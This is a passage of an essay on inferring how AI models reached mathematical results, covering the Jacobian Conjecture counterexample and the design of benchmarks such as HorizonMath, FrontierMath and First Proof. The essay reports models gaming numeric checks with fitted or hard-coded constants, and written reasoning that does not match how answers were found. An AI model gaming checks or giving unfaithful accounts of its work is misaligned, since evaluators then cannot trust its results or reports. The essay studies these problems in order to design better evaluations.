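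*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives the most elementary reconstruction. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. Van den Essen sets c = x + x²y + x³z and assumes that z appears in a and b only to the first power, so the determinant is quadratic in z. Setting the coefficients of z² and z to zero, and taking the simplest option at each step, leaves only a few unknown numbers. Requiring the rest of the determinant to be constant fixes these numbers, and the result is Alpöge's map in different coordinates.

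A good undergraduate could carry out every step, but the choice of c came from knowing Alpöge's counterexample. Stefan Maubach had remarked on the phone that its third component is a "fake coordinate", a component of a map with nonzero constant Jacobian determinant that cannot belong to an invertible polynomial map. The word "fake" reminded van den Essen of the polynomial x + x²y. Van den Essen admits to first assuming that extending x + x²y itself to a counterexample in three dimensions was too much to hope for, but this later turned out to be possible.

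At least three quite different arguments lead to essentially the same map: Tao's factorizations, Gao's tangent lines and van den Essen's algebra. Each shows that the map can be derived. Fable may have used one of them, a version of the symmetric search, or something nobody has thought of. A persuasive explanation is especially weak evidence of how Fable found the map, because mathematicians were looking for one and would probably have found one wherever the map came from.

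### Reruns after the announcement

A more direct approach is to see whether a model can find the map again. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit tried this with two copies of Fable. The first copy saw the map and wrote directions for finding it without revealing the map itself. The second received only the directions. SonOfLilit had the first copy add hints when the second got stuck and remove details when it succeeded.

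The second copy eventually succeeded, but it had a lot of help from its directions, which were to look in three dimensions instead of two, seek a three-to-one map instead of a two-to-one map, and combine two functions whose determinants cancel except where x = 0. SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, thought a short summary of these ideas would probably not be enough for Fable to succeed consistently.

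The experiment shows that Fable can carry out a derivation when pointed in the right direction, but not that it could have chosen that direction itself. SonOfLilit kept adjusting the hints until they led to a known answer, so the successful run may be no closer to the original than van den Essen's reconstruction.

A rerun without tailored hints would be better evidence. If an internal version of OpenAI's Codex, with web search switched off, produced the map from only the statement of the conjecture, that would rule out lookup during the run. The model could still have recalled the formula unless its training data ended before July 19, because the formula spread across the internet within hours and is short enough to memorize.

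Even with older training data, the wording of the request could help. Anyone who asks for a counterexample in three dimensions reveals that the conjecture is false there. Before July 2026, a system might have tried to prove the conjecture or looked for a counterexample in two dimensions. AlphaEvolve improved on Nikodym sets after the team told it that better ones existed, which shows how valuable such information can be. A successful rerun by Codex would be evidence about what Codex can do, not about how Fable found the map.

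### The missing record

According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, neither the prompts nor the model's output was public in July 2026. In September, van den Essen wrote that it was still "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. No transcript or detailed account appears to have come out since.

It is also unclear how the work was divided between the mathematicians and Fable. Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Mathew and Alpöge are both mathematicians, and either could have suggested a symmetry, a relevant paper or the idea of looking for a three-to-one map. If the prompt contained only the statement of the conjecture, Fable would deserve much more of the credit.

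Publishing the conversation would answer that question and would probably show whether Fable ran programs or opened web pages. It might not show how Fable got its first idea, because Anthropic does not reveal the model's full chain of thought to users. If Vitushkin's example or the Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu draft influenced Fable through its training, even a complete log might not contain a reference to either.

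## What different evaluation designs allow an evaluator to infer

Outsiders cannot reconstruct how Fable found its map, partly because the run was not a planned test. An evaluator who plans a test can rule out some ways of reaching the answer before the system starts. Several groups have done this by using problems that are open or whose solutions are unpublished, and each group's test has a different weakness.

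### Open problems with automatic checks

HorizonMath contains ten solved problems for calibration and 103 unsolved ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved seven of the calibration problems and six of the unsolved ones, 13 of 113 in total.

Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a constant that mathematicians know only numerically. Because the prompt gives up to five significant digits, a model can tune a meaningless formula until it fits. One model added π/104 to an expression that was slightly off. Wang and colleagues guard against this by checking more digits than they reveal. They also have a second language model reject answers that use hard-coded constants, fitted coefficients, numerical integration or numerical root-finding.

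The second filter rejected many answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules: 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro, 16 from GPT-5.6 Sol Max, and 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol running in the coding tool Codex. Access to code probably made it easier to approximate a number without finding a formula for it, though the two versions of Sol also differed in reasoning effort. The Codex version solved ten problems, three fewer than Sol Max.

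The detailed rules against numerical methods apply to formulas, so a model can still find a construction numerically. Wang and colleagues wanted problems that resist numerical optimization, but one of their six new results came from it. GPT-5.4 Pro had to position 128 thin triangles, each with a different slope, so that together they cover as little area as possible. It submitted a program that starts from five arrangements, shifts groups of triangles by smaller and smaller steps, and keeps the shifts that reduce the area. The final arrangement covers an area of 0.1091, compared with 0.1148 for AlphaEvolve's. Choosing the groups and the starting arrangements took some understanding, but the program found the positions by enumeration.

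Another of the six results lowers an upper bound on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains certain patterns. GPT-5.4 Pro added one term, −0.0778λ⁵, to a cubic polynomial given in the prompt, which reduced the base of the exponential bound from 3.7992 to 3.6961. Wang and colleagues suggest a reason why a fifth power would help, but they cannot tell whether the model found the term through that reasoning or just by trying various powers and coefficients, because OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning private.

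FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of 50 problems from Epoch AI, including the search for elliptic curves of rank at least 30. Each problem has its own verifier, and Epoch AI looked for problems on which brute force is hopeless. A verifier can confirm that an object works but cannot show that no such object exists, so some of the problems may be unsolvable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that probably 10 to 40 percent of them are. On that estimate, even a perfect system would solve only 30 to 45 of the 50, so failing any one problem is weak evidence that a system lacks the ability to solve such problems.

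Models get four attempts at each problem, with Python, a command line and web search. They can look up methods and run computational searches, so a success is evidence about the model and tools together. Epoch AI retires problems once someone solves them and does not report percentage scores. In June 2026 it also stopped displaying failed attempts.

The verifiers also cannot establish who did the work, so Epoch AI's labels for who solved a problem depend on what the solvers choose to report. In August 2026 it marked a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, because one of the solvers had said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible. A day later it provisionally credited AI with a different problem, which three people and Claude had solved together. In September it added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental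 but did not work autonomously.

### Formal proofs under a fixed budget

In FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could use Python, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

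A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent.

Extra attempts outside the official test make the two successes look less like luck. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that each set of solutions contains three distinct arguments. This variety is some evidence against recall, because a model reciting a single stored proof would probably give the same argument every time.

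The first of these problems, number 74, concerns infinite graphs in which every finite part becomes bipartite (colorable with two colors, with no edge joining vertices of the same color) after very few edges are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly the number of removed edges grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colors are always enough. Because the theorem covers infinitely many graphs, no program could have established it by checking graphs one at a time. A formal proof of a general statement is therefore better evidence against enumeration than a single object, although the proof may still use a remembered argument.

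The $300 budget pays for the model's output, so leaving a program running to enumerate candidates uses only time. At a billion simple checks per second, a program can check about 2.6 × 10^14 candidates in 72 hours, more than a hundred million times the number of trial divisions needed to factor Cole's number.

Even this budget was hard to enforce because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1, the oldest on the list, because it had cost $405.

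Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide mathematical ability, because a model could find a proof and still score zero if it failed to formalize it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares the 18-page proof of the unit distance result with its formal version, which has 1.2 million lines of code because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

### What "open" and "unpublished" mean

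First Proof addresses contamination differently, by using problems whose solutions are not public. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten questions that they had already answered in their own unpublished research. According to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), they allowed one week, less time than one of the problems had taken the mathematicians who posed it. Because the problems have already been solved, evaluators know that they are solvable and have some idea of how hard each one is.

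The team tried the questions on language models beforehand to check that the answers were not in the training data. This is a weak test, because a model can train on a solution and still fail to reproduce it. Within days of the announcement, someone found a partial proof of one problem online. Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem, had overlooked the proof on his own website, and the Wayback Machine had archived a copy.

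Nobody can guarantee that a problem is unpublished, because even the author of a proof can forget having posted it. "Unpublished" means that the contributors do not remember releasing the solution and that a search did not find it. Calling a problem "open" is a similar claim about a much larger literature. For example, in October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved, asked ChatGPT about it, and immediately received a reference to a solution.

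Even a careful literature search may miss some existing solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the problems on a list have an overlooked solution, and that the search finds 80 percent of these solutions. After the evaluator removes the problems whose solutions were found, about 2 percent of the rest still have one, which would be one or two problems in a set of 68. A well-studied problem should be less likely to have an overlooked solution than an obscure one.

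The age of a problem is a poor guide to how hard people have tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously works on it. Epoch AI therefore requires even the least notable problems in its collection to be at least ten years old and to have been worked on by at least two independent teams. Bloom likewise chose mostly Erdős problems that had received a lot of attention. Choosing problems this way makes an overlooked solution less likely, but still possible.

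Open problems can also be solved soon after an evaluator selects them. By October 29, 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI points out that the models it had tested by then had published knowledge cutoffs of June or earlier, before any of these solutions existed. For later models, an evaluator can drop the problems solved before each model's cutoff, but the test shrinks as more problems are solved.

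In the second round of First Proof, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, which removed uncertainty about human help. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Thirty referees graded 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing who or what had written them. They also checked the citations, which can expose borrowed arguments that a Lean check would accept. New systems need new grading, and the problems no longer guard against recall or lookup once their solutions are public.

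### Which routes each design excludes

The table compares the main design choices. "Open" means that the system could still use the route.

| Design | Recall | Lookup | Enumeration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | Excludes stored answers if there are too many to store; methods stay open | Excludes stored answers; online solvers stay open | Open | Works only for problems that a program can generate |
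| Varied parameters | Excludes single objects; general formulas stay open | Same as recall | Open, especially for small cases | A generator for every problem; more copying errors in large cases |
| Open problems | Excludes finished solutions if none exists; methods stay open | Same as recall | Open | Some problems may be unsolvable, and solved ones need replacing |
| Unpublished problems | Excludes finished solutions if none has leaked; methods stay open | Same as recall | Open | Few problems, often expert grading, and little chance of reuse |
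| No network | Open | Excludes the web; local files stay open | Open | Loss of current literature |
| No code | Open | Open if the system can still search | Excludes large searches; short ones in text stay open | Loss of calculation and checking |
| Fixed budget | Open | Open | Excludes only searches too large for the budget | Slow derivations may run out of time |
| Full run records | Excludes nothing and may not reveal recall | Excludes nothing but reveals lookup | Excludes nothing but reveals enumeration | Time to read them; possible leaks of answers |

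Several of these choices work best together. For example, fresh instances work better with a network ban, which keeps a system from sending them to an online solver. None of the designs prevents a system from recalling a method, but an evaluator would rarely want to prevent this, since mathematicians also rely on known methods.

Removing tools has a similar drawback. Cole relied on published theorems, a table of remainders and extensive sifting, so a test that banned lookup and computation would have excluded his work. It would measure what a system can do unaided, which may differ from what it can do in practice. A model without code may also derive a correct construction and then make an arithmetic mistake that a one-line program would have caught.

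An evaluator can run the same fresh problems with and without a tool instead of banning it outright. If a system solves 80 percent with code and 75 percent without, it evidently does not need large searches for most of them. If its score without code drops to 5 percent, it needs code, though perhaps for checking rather than searching. Adamczewski and Bloom report that access to the offline papers made no difference to accuracy on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. Restricting literature access would have had little effect on those systems' scores, but this may not be true of other problems.

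### Matching the evidence to the claim

Someone who needs a mathematical object needs only a valid example of it. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the positions. Before August 2026, nobody knew of one with 668 rows. Levent Alpöge then posted one on X that three people had found with Claude. A program can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in 334 positions. An engineer who wants to use the matrix in an error-correcting code has no reason to care whether Claude recalled a recipe, ran a search or had a new idea.

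A company that says its model can solve such problems is making a larger claim. It has to report which tools the model had, how much help people gave, how much the attempts cost and how many failed, much as Tao asked in the ICM lecture. If the claim is about the model together with its tools, the company does not have to separate recall from enumeration.

Reported costs can leave out failed attempts. Astra's two successful attempts in FrontierMath Erdős cost $465 together, but the whole benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten results of August 2026 would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but he gave no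 number. The $200 figure therefore doesn't include the cost of those failed attempts.

OpenAI disclosed more about its October results, including that each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The 372 groups of results amount to about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted, but OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63 percent of those groups, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

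Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues describe the accompanying "reasoning traces" as compressed summaries. The October figures therefore support a claim about how often the system succeeded on problems OpenAI chose, but reveal little about how it did so.

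The route matters most for claims about reasoning or about performance on unseen problems. Imagine a test with 50 problems whose answers are online and 50 whose answers are not:

| System | Answers online | Answers not online | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, mostly recall and lookup | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40% |
| B, mostly derivation | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% |

A and B have the same total, but on new problems without published answers, A would probably solve almost none and B about 40 percent. Success by enumeration also doesn't carry over to larger problems. A search that takes one hour to cover 2^40 candidates would take about 120 years to cover 2^60. An evaluator who expects the system to face larger problems should therefore test it at several sizes, with and without code, and keep the full run records.

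### Results alone or evidence of the route

If an evaluator draws test problems at random from those a system will face in use, and gives it the same tools and budget, its success rate in the test estimates its success rate in use. This is a good statistical reason to ignore whether the system succeeds by recall, lookup, enumeration or derivation, since it can use the same mixture of methods later. If half of an engineer's problems have published solutions, a system that finds those solutions is useful, and a test that excluded those problems would underestimate how useful it is.

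Evidence of how a model reached its answer can also be misleading. In Patel's experiments, models wrote steps that looked like a search but often did not act on them. A company that had to prove its system reasoned could train it to write persuasive derivations without changing how it finds answers. People rarely have to prove that they reasoned. Mathematicians accept a valid counterexample from a colleague who cannot explain where the idea came from, and they learn about that colleague's ability from their later work.

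Evaluators can seldom draw a random sample of future problems, especially future research problems, so they test on existing problems and use the results to predict performance on new ones. Many existing problems have published answers, which future problems will lack, so a score that depends on those answers will overstate future performance. Testing on more problems of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Evidence of how a system reached its answer also helps to assign credit, since a system that reproduces a construction from a blog post has not discovered it.

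The argument for judging a system by its results alone is convincing when the test closely matches the intended use. Claims about reasoning and discovery usually go beyond the results, so the people who make them should have to provide evidence of how the system reached its answer. The model's own account is weak evidence of this. Success on large, new instances without network access is better evidence, because it lets the evaluator rule out stored answers without trusting anything the model writes. To tell whether the system enumerated candidates or derived the answer, the evaluator still needs to compare runs with and without code or read the programs that the system ran.
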